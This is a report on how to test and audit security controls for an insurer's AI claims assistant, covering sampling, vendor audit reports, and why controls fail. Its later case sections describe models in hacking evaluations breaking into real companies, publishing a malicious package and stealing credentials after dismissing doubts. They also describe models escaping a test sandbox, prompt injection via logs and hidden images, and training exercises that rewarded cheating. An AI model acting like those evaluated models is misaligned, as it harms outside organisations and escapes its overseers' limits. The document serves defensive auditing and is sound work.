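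A bound of 5% might be good enough for many financial controls. If clerks make accidental mistakes on up to 5% of routine invoices, the errors are usually scattered among large and small amounts, and the auditor can estimate how much money is at stake. Financial auditors also have to consider dishonest people, and the PCAOB warns that controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than error. But the insurer has a public email address, so anyone can try to attack it, and attackers can choose when and how.

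Suppose employees check exception requests carefully, but on Friday evenings one person clears the queue by approving everything. If 90 of the 1,800 approvals happen then, the overall failure rate is 5%. A thief who notices that replies come unusually fast on Friday evenings will send his requests then, and the control will fail on every one of them.

A random sample is also very unlikely to include one particular theft. If one approval out of 1,800 released a file to a thief, a sample of 60 has a 3.3% chance of including it. The auditor would need to read 1,710 approvals to have a 95% chance of including it.

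She can improve the test by adding a second selection of approvals that look suspicious. A short program could search all 1,800 for decisions made within a few seconds, recipients who obtained files on several customers, and addresses that nobody had used before that week. She has to leave these cases out when she calculates the exception rate, because she didn't choose them at random. Changing the searches from time to time also helps. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them, and being unpredictable is even more useful if an employee might be helping the thief.

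### What is different about an AI system

An auditor often can't assume that the claims assistant will stay the same all year, as she usually could with an ordinary payroll program, because the insurer rents the model and the supplier may update or withdraw it. Some suppliers offer a fixed version, which helps until they retire it.

Benchmarking therefore suits some controls much better than others. The PCAOB considers it most suitable when auditors can match a control to a defined program, the program seldom changes, and a reliable record shows when the versions in use were compiled. The mail program can meet all three conditions, but C1 may meet none of them if it relies on a rented model to recognise injected instructions. In that case, last year's result is weak evidence about this year's filter. At a minimum, the insurer should log which version of the model handled each email.

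The insurer's own staff change the system too. If they edit the model's instructions or tools every week, a quarter contains 13 slightly different systems, and a sample of 60 includes only four or five cases from each. If five cases from one week show no exceptions, the 95% upper confidence bound on that week's exception rate is still 45%.

This could affect even C2. Suppose the assistant writes the summary that employees rely on for approvals. In September someone edits its instructions to make summaries shorter, and the assistant stops mentioning when the recipient isn't the policyholder. The mail program and the approvers haven't changed, but the approvals get worse. An attacker might also influence the summary through hidden text in an email. The insurer should have ordinary code put the recipient's address and the customer's name on the approval screen, taken directly from the message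 and the database.

Re-performance is also harder because a model can respond differently to the same input. If the auditor gives the assistant an August email again and gets a different reply, that doesn't show that anything went wrong in August. If the model's output was stored at the time, she can re-perform only the control. The mail program should make the same decision about the stored message as it did in August, provided she also gives it the address that was on file then. If the control is itself a model, she can run it on the same email 20 times and report how many times it blocks the email, because a filter that blocks a dangerous email in 18 of 20 runs would pass most single checks.

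Much of this testing has no settled method. NIST (2026) describes three workshops and a literature review on monitoring AI systems after deployment, which produced repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. For now, an insurer and its auditor have to agree on their own tests, and they should write them down before they see any results.

### When to test again

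A yearly audit is too slow for a system that changes every week, but the insurer can't repeat a thousand-attempt trial after every edit. It can decide in advance which changes call for which tests:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates or replaces the model | The full attack trial of C1, the eight look-ups for C3 and the summaries that approvers see |
| Staff edit the model's instructions | A short fixed set of attacks and ordinary emails |
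| The assistant gets a new tool or data source | The threat model, then C2 and C3 |
| Engineers change the mail program, its backup or the database log | Test messages for C2 and the log fields that C3 needs |
| New employees approve exceptions, or the number of approvals jumps | A fresh sample of approvals |
| An attack or a near miss occurs | A replay of the event, then every control it got past |
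| Researchers publish a new kind of attack | The design of each control it might defeat |

The row about employees follows the PCAOB, which lists changes in key personnel and in the volume of transactions among the factors that affect a control's risk. The last row is easy to overlook because nothing at the insurer has changed. In their May 2026 guidance, six agencies ask organisations to keep assessing agents against evolving threat models, according to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026).

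Small edits can add up, so the insurer should also run the full trial every quarter, even if no single change has required it.

Some checks are cheap enough to run all the time:

- Every hour, a script uses the assistant's account to send a fictitious customer's details to an address that isn't on the record. The mail program should hold the message.
- Every night, another script compares all the messages sent with the approvals. It would have found the 12 unapproved messages the next morning.
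- A monitor counts the assistant's tool calls in the log. The average is 28 a minute, so ten minutes without any during the working day probably means that logging has failed.
- Whenever the mail program starts, the system compares its code and settings with the version that the auditor tested.

Continuous checks matter because a quarterly test can find a fault three months late. According to TechRadar, Anthropic disclosed that a fabricated tip sent by one of its models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. But none of the scripts in the list can be used to determine whether a customer's brother was entitled to her file, so people have to keep sampling those decisions.

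The insurer also needs to check its controls before it restarts the assistant after an incident. In voluntary practices published on 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA recommend confirming that monitors, logs, network rules and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent, according to the National Law Review (2026). The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and their definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection. But the same check would be just as sensible after an injection attack on the claims assistant.

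### What outside reports cover

The insurer can't audit its model supplier's data centres, so it will probably ask for a report from an independent auditor. The most common kind in the United States is a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm prepares under the AICPA's rules. It covers a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

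A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and results. A buyer who wants to know whether the supplier's controls kept working needs Type 2. Likewise, the PCAOB tells financial auditors that a supplier's report without tests of the controls and their results provides no evidence of operating effectiveness.

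Even a Type 2 report needs careful reading. The PCAOB has auditors consider the period, the scope, the controls tested and the results. The insurer should look for four things in particular:

- Does the report cover the model service that the insurer uses, or only the supplier's older products?
- Which exceptions did the auditor find?
- Has the supplier changed anything since the period ended? A report that runs to March doesn't cover a model released in June.
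- Does the supplier assume that its customers have controls of their own? It may expect them to restrict who can use their access keys, and its own controls may not be enough if the insurer doesn't.

SOC 2 doesn't require simulated attacks. An AI supplier can get a clean report for its controls over staff access, software changes and backups even if nobody has measured how well its model resists prompt injection. The report is still useful, because an attacker who can log in to the supplier's systems doesn't need to trick the model to steal from them.

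ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate shows that an outside body has checked whether the organisation has a working management system, with assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. It doesn't show that any particular model or agent is secure. A certified insurer ought to have somebody responsible for C2, but customers can't learn from the certificate whether that person noticed the 12 messages.

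In Illinois, SB 315 requires annual outside audits of large AI developers from 2028. The insurer only rents a model, so the law might cover its supplier but would not cover the claims assistant. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the voluntary October practices also advise organisations to have independent auditors and evaluators assess their control, monitoring and detection measures.

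### Controls that run perfectly and stop nothing

A security engineer could object that sampling records only shows whether a control ran consistently. Suppose C1 checks emails against the list of forty forbidden phrases. It scans all 900,000 emails in the quarter, the logs are complete, and the auditor finds no exceptions in a sample of 60. C1 has operated exactly as designed, but any attacker who rewords his instructions will still get past it.

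The objection is right about tests of operating effectiveness. Auditors also test design, but their usual method isn't strong enough here. The PCAOB considers a walkthrough ordinarily sufficient for testing design. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one transaction through the company's processes, questioning staff and reading documents. This works well for checking whether a large payment needs a second signature. But an auditor reading the forty phrases would also have to know how attackers reword things, and many auditors don't.

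Whether the list passes depends on how the insurer words the control objective. If the objective is to scan every incoming email for known injection phrases, the list meets it by definition. But one successful attack is enough to show that the list fails if the objective is that no email can cause a record to be sent to the wrong address. An auditor with no experience of attacking models can still insist on the second kind of objective and ask for the results of an attack trial before accepting the design.

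Paperwork can also become the goal. When NIST published a draft of the current SP 800-53A, it warned that control assessments are not about "generating paperwork to pass inspections or audits" (NIST, 2021). If the insurer makes the reason field compulsory, some employees will type "OK" into it 1,800 times a quarter. The auditor will then have complete records that don't show why the decisions were made, which is a good reason to re-perform decisions instead of just checking that the field is full.

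Attack trials can't replace the records either. C2 stopped every theft in the insurer's trial, but 12 messages bypassed it in August. If C1 were switched off a tenth of the time and attacks arrived at random, the share of otherwise successful attacks it stopped would fall from two-thirds to 60%. A thief who could tell when it was off could avoid the filter by attacking then.

The insurer should therefore test the design first, because auditing a year of records for a list of forty phrases would achieve little. The auditor should then spend most of their time on C2, because it depends on employees who are tired on Friday evenings and the insurer relies on it when the filter fails.

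## Why controls that look complete on the map fail, and which test shows it

The insurer's control map had "C2, address rule" in the same cell both when a policyholder could have used the rule's wording to steal a file and on the August evening when 12 messages went out through a server that didn't apply the rule. Nobody could have found either fault by reading the map. Several cases that companies made public in 2026 involved similar faults, and the right test would have exposed most of them with fairly little effort.

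### The attack takes another path

The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a test of a chatbot that removed dangerous code from users' messages before it replied. The testers sent a message containing code, which the chatbot handled safely, and then asked it to summarise the application's log, which still held the original message. The chatbot loaded that uncleaned version into a browser running in the background, and this gave the testers access to other cloud resources that the application used.

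A control map would have listed input cleaning as a defence against this attack, and the company had input cleaning. A data-flow diagram would probably have shown the second route if somebody had drawn the log as a data store that the chatbot reads.

The claims assistant may well have the same fault. C1, the injection filter, passes suspicious emails to staff as tickets, and the assistant can read past tickets. Instructions that C1 blocked could reach the model later inside a ticket, because C1 doesn't scan tickets. To check, a tester sends a harmless marked message that C1 will block, finds every place that stores it, and sees whether the assistant can retrieve it from any of them. That should take an hour or two.

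Testers should also send the same message as an image, because the insurer's customers regularly send photographs of dented cars, and a filter that reads only text won't inspect them. In another assessment, Mandiant's testers hid instructions in a picture displayed at the size of a single pixel. No person would notice it, but the model read the instructions and followed them.

A map can also list a full set of controls for attacks that cannot happen to the system. One organisation's leaders told their security team to guard against model theft and training data poisoning, but their application sent its requests to an outside company's model, so they had no model or training data of their own to protect. Jurgen Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns* that companies worry about poisoned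 models and forget basic security controls.

### The attacker's route is on the approved list

A company's source-code assistant sent the company's code to Mandiant's testers, even though a control covered the path the code took. The control let the assistant send data only to approved domains. GitHub was one of them, and according to Help Net Security, the testers had given the assistant an access token for their own GitHub repository. The control worked as designed and let the transfer through.

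Allowing outbound traffic only to approved domains can fail to prevent data theft, even though it looks like a good control on the map. GitHub, for example, hosts the company's code and everyone else's under one domain name, and anyone can open an account. If the company approves that domain to reach its own repositories, it also allows traffic to an attacker's.

Either of two narrower rules would probably have stopped the transfer. The company could have allowed only its own GitHub account, or it could have made the assistant's tools refuse any credential the company hadn't issued, since the assistant presumably needed the testers' token to write to their repository.

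A test that tries an unlisted domain and finds it blocked won't reveal this fault. The threat model should list who else can receive data at each approved destination. A tester can then try to send a harmless marked file to an account there that the company doesn't own, which takes minutes.

A list of approved software can fail in the same way. The September edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes an intrusion at a software company where an AI coding assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned. The attacker then spread malicious code through about 100 internal repositories and poisoned a package under the company's official name, which another employee later installed. A list that approves packages by name would have allowed it. Mandiant recommends also checking a cryptographic checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

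The original C2 had this fault too, because the thief's own address was on file. The repaired rule could have it again, because the insurer has since added brokers and lawyers to their clients' records, and a thief who registers as someone's broker will be on the approved list. A tester should therefore try to register a fictitious broker before testing the mail program.

### Everyone believes the control is on

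Unlike the controls in the earlier cases, the one described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) did not exist, although two companies thought it did.

Irregular, an outside firm, was hosting tests of how well Anthropic's models can hack. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. In its prompt, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

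OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test, and Anthropic then went through 141,006 of its past runs. In six of them a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. Three organisations were affected:

- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, which shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
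- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The model stole credentials from it and used them to get further into that company's infrastructure.
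- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application through well-known weaknesses.

The earliest of these runs date from April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July. The first two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

A control map for the test environment would have listed "no internet access" as the control for almost every way a model could harm outsiders. A threat model would have contained the same mistake, because people draw the connections they believe exist. The companies needed to do an operating test before each run by trying to open an outside website from inside the environment, which takes seconds. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

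Reading transcripts afterwards is a poor substitute for watching runs live. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts later. With six bad runs among 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 has a 4% chance of including at least one. Reviewers would need to read about 55,000 transcripts for a 95% chance.

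Passing the website test isn't enough either. Dandotia's *When the agent escapes* describes how models got out of OpenAI's environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in its only permitted route to the outside, a service for fetching software packages. An attempt to open a website from inside would have failed, and the testers would have concluded that the environment was sealed. Anthropic therefore also wants evaluators to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment, before the real evaluation.

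A key recorded as cancelled may also still work, and the test is to try logging in with it. SC Media's *Gemini hacked three companies*, a commentary on similar break-ins by a Google model during tests, cites a count by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked keys. Of the leaked keys and passwords that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026.

### The control is the model's own judgement

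With the connection open, little except the model's judgement could keep it away from real companies. Anthropic had switched off the filters its public models have because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The company believes those filters would have blocked the attacks.

The models' judgement varied a good deal. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but carried on each time. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then dismissed the concern, partly because the computer's clock gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. Only the research model stopped after concluding that its target was real, and by then it had already broken in.

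The model stopped in one run out of six. Anthropic warns against drawing much from this, since these were three separate incidents, not a controlled comparison. It sees some sign that newer models behave better. Still, five failures in six are discouraging for anyone deciding what to rely on, even if the true failure rate is much lower.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. By the end of August it had added two problems with the models themselves: reasoning towards a convenient conclusion, and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It was also planning an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The cause matters for how Anthropic trains its models, but the advice to a company that uses them is still to put a control outside the model.

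A map does not show this fault because "the assistant refuses unauthorised transfers" and a rule in the mail program can each fill a cell. The source-code assistant had to decide whether the testers' security exercise was genuine, and nothing else checked its decision.

The insurer's red team can send harmful requests directly to the tools, in the model's place, to find out which controls rely only on the model's judgement. If a request succeeds, only the model was preventing it. C2 would block a misdirected file, but the ticket asking for a new address would go through. An attack trial can then measure how often the model writes such a ticket.

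Careful wording of the instructions helps slightly. Anthropic now advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the model does have access, relying on the second statement will lead it to misread everything it finds. The recommended wording is correct whether or not the network is connected, although the model still has to follow it.

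### Two controls fail together

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. People often justify a weak control by pointing to another behind it. How much protection the second control adds depends on whether it fails on the same attacks.

Suppose the insurer puts a second filter behind C1 and that each misses 10% of attacks. The share that gets past both is:

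joint miss rate = (share the first misses) × (share of those that the second also misses)

If the failures are independent, the second filter misses 10% of the attacks that get past the first, and the joint miss rate is 10% × 10% = 1%. If both filters miss exactly the same attacks, the second misses everything that reaches it, and the joint rate is 10% × 100% = 10%, the same as the insurer would get with one filter.

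The two separate miss rates can't tell the insurer which of these it has. It has to run the same attacks against both filters and record both verdicts on each one. Here is an invented result for 1,000 attacks:

| | Second filter catches it | Second filter misses it |
|---|---|---|
| C1 catches it | 860 | 40 |
| C1 misses it | 40 | 60 |

Each filter misses 100 attacks, or 10%. Both filters miss the same 60, or 6%, which is six times the rate expected if their misses were independent. Adding the second filter therefore removes only 40% of C1's misses, when the insurer might have hoped for 90%. If the testers had used a different set of attacks for each filter, they would have measured the same 10% miss rates but could not have measured the overlap.

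This overlap is quite likely if both filters use the same rented model, or if both read text and ignore pictures. Even the 6% figure applies only to these 1,000 attacks. A thief who adapts his attack is looking for the 60 that get past both filters.

Different kinds of controls can also share a weakness. C2 and C3 both identify the customer by the address on file, so a thief who gets that address changed defeats both. C1 doesn't detect him either, because his request for "my file" contains no hidden instructions. The map shows three controls in three rows, but changing one field defeats them all. The insurer can discover this by listing the data each control relies on, or by changing the address on a fictitious record and seeing whether anything reacts.

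Similarly, the prompt in Anthropic's evaluations could have been a second layer, but Anthropic wrote it assuming that the first layer, isolation, worked. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that whatever it reached was simulated, which made matters worse when the isolation failed.

Outside suppliers can spread one weakness across many customers. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* reports that a Meta model reached the internet and exploited an outside service because of a misconfigured test run by Irregular. Google's incidents also happened in a test run by Irregular. These accounts don't establish that the same setting was wrong each time, but a company that hires the evaluator its competitors use should probably check for itself that the test environment is isolated.

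### Nobody set a limit

The accounting agent incident in Mandiant's report involved no attacker. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds background missing from Help Net Security's account. A financial company was using the agent to reconcile its ledger. When the agent reached a corrupted value, the tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the problem. The loop also disrupted live transactions.

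The bill was about $50,000 for 15,000 calls, or roughly $3.30 a call. Capping the agent at 100 calls per ledger entry would have limited the cost of this entry to about $330. A better injection filter would have made no difference, because there was no injection.

The catalogue does well here. OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications ranks "unbounded consumption" sixth, up from tenth the year before, according to SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption*. The insurer's map has an empty row for Cost Harvesting. A team that treats the catalogue only as a list of attacks might still skip that row because it thinks nobody would bother to attack its finances.

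To test a limit, the insurer can give the assistant a task it can't complete and count the calls until something stops it. Forcepoint, a security company, did this in a simulation with a research agent whose source kept suggesting more topics. The agent made one call with limits and 500 without them. Forcepoint had capped the demonstration at 500 calls, so the ratio means little, but the limits did work.

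A limit only works on requests that pass through it. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that a criminal with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly a million dollars. Thieves like this send their requests straight to the model's supplier, so they would bypass a cap in the claims assistant's own program. The insurer therefore also needs a cap on its account with the supplier, and should test it by using the key from outside the assistant. Alerts may not give much warning. One group checked its stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts.

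If the insurer sets a hard cap on daily spending, someone who sends enough long emails can use up the budget by noon and leave real customers without replies. A cap for each email and each sender reduces this problem. The assistant averages four calls per email, so a cap of 40 calls per email would interrupt very few customers.

### The alert fires and nobody acts

A detection test that stops when the alert appears stops too early, because a reviewer can still dismiss a correct alert. The closest published example comes from the training of Anthropic's models and involved no attack. Automated monitors flagged faulty training exercises, such as ones where a model could score well by cheating, and a person reviewed each flag. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new exercises faster than it could check them. It found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so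 the faulty exercises stayed in use longer than they should have.

The monitors had worked in these cases. Any test that checked only whether they raised a flag would have given them full marks.

At the insurer, C3 with its second condition produces about two false alerts a day, or 180 a quarter. If one real theft also triggered it, an employee who closed every alert unread would be right 180 times out of 181, so a high rate of correct decisions doesn't show that anyone is reading the alerts. The insurer can check by adding one realistic, unannounced test alert a week. Correct responses to all 13 in a quarter would be reassuring but fairly weak evidence, since staff could still be mishandling up to 21% of such alerts (the 95% upper bound). The insurer should also have someone else reassess a sample of the dismissed alerts.

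Sometimes a warning reaches people who don't recognise it. In TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, Jyotika Singh of Forcepoint says that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely look at how agents are designed. Forcepoint has products to sell, but the insurer can easily check the claim by creating a harmless spike in spending and seeing who responds.

### How common each cause is

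The cases above show that each fault can happen, or for ignored alerts that something close to it can, but there is no good evidence yet on how common the faults are. The cases come mostly from security companies with services to sell and from AI developers reporting on themselves. Mandiant describes missing basic controls as one of its most consistent findings, but it gives no count of clients, and organisations that hire it may differ from those that don't.

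In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the data-security vendor Cyera tried to count cases of damage by AI agents at organisations. It reviewed more than 7,200 public reports and verified 344 cases between September 2023 and May 2026. In 188 of them (55%), there was no outside attacker, which is a reason to take missing limits on agents seriously. The report's detailed figures are less reliable. For one group of 137 incidents, the text gives 19 cases of financial harm but the chart gives 10, and the chart's figures add up to 138.

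Public reports are also a biased sample. People notice a $50,000 bill or a deleted database, but a file sent to the wrong person may go unnoticed, and the companies that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't detected the break-ins. Shared weaknesses are probably the most undercounted cause, because an investigator who finds one failed control has little reason to check whether the next one would have failed too.

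Anthropic's review does give a rate, six runs in 141,006, but it covers only one developer's hacking tests, run with the usual filters off. The insurer couldn't use any of this evidence to rank the causes by frequency, but it can rank the tests by cost and by what they can find.

### Which method finds which cause

In the table below, "yes" means that competent people using the method would normally find the fault. "Maybe" means that finding it depends on which route they happen to try or which control they examine. The marks are judgements based on the cases above. The working days are invented for an operation of the insurer's size, so only their rough ratios matter.

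A threat model finds the most faults for the effort involved, but it can't reveal a control that everyone wrongly believes is on. Emulation might find any of these faults, but it is the most laborious way to look for a particular one. The narrow checks described earlier, such as trying an old key or sending a file to an outside account, take less effort than anything in the table, but somebody has to suspect the fault before they think of the check.

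| Cause | Catalogue map | Threat model | Emulation | Attack trial | Detection test | Operating test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control not on the attack's path | No | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| Attacker's route on the approved list | No | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | No | No |
| Control believed to be on, but off | No | No | Maybe | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Control is the model's judgement | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
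| Two controls share a weakness | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Yes, for filters | No | No |
| No limit set | Yes | Yes | Maybe | No | No | No |
| Alert fires and nobody acts | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, if it includes a drill | Yes |
| Working days, first time | 2 | 5 | 40 | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| Working days, each repeat | 1 | 1 | 20 | 2 | Under 1 | 3 |
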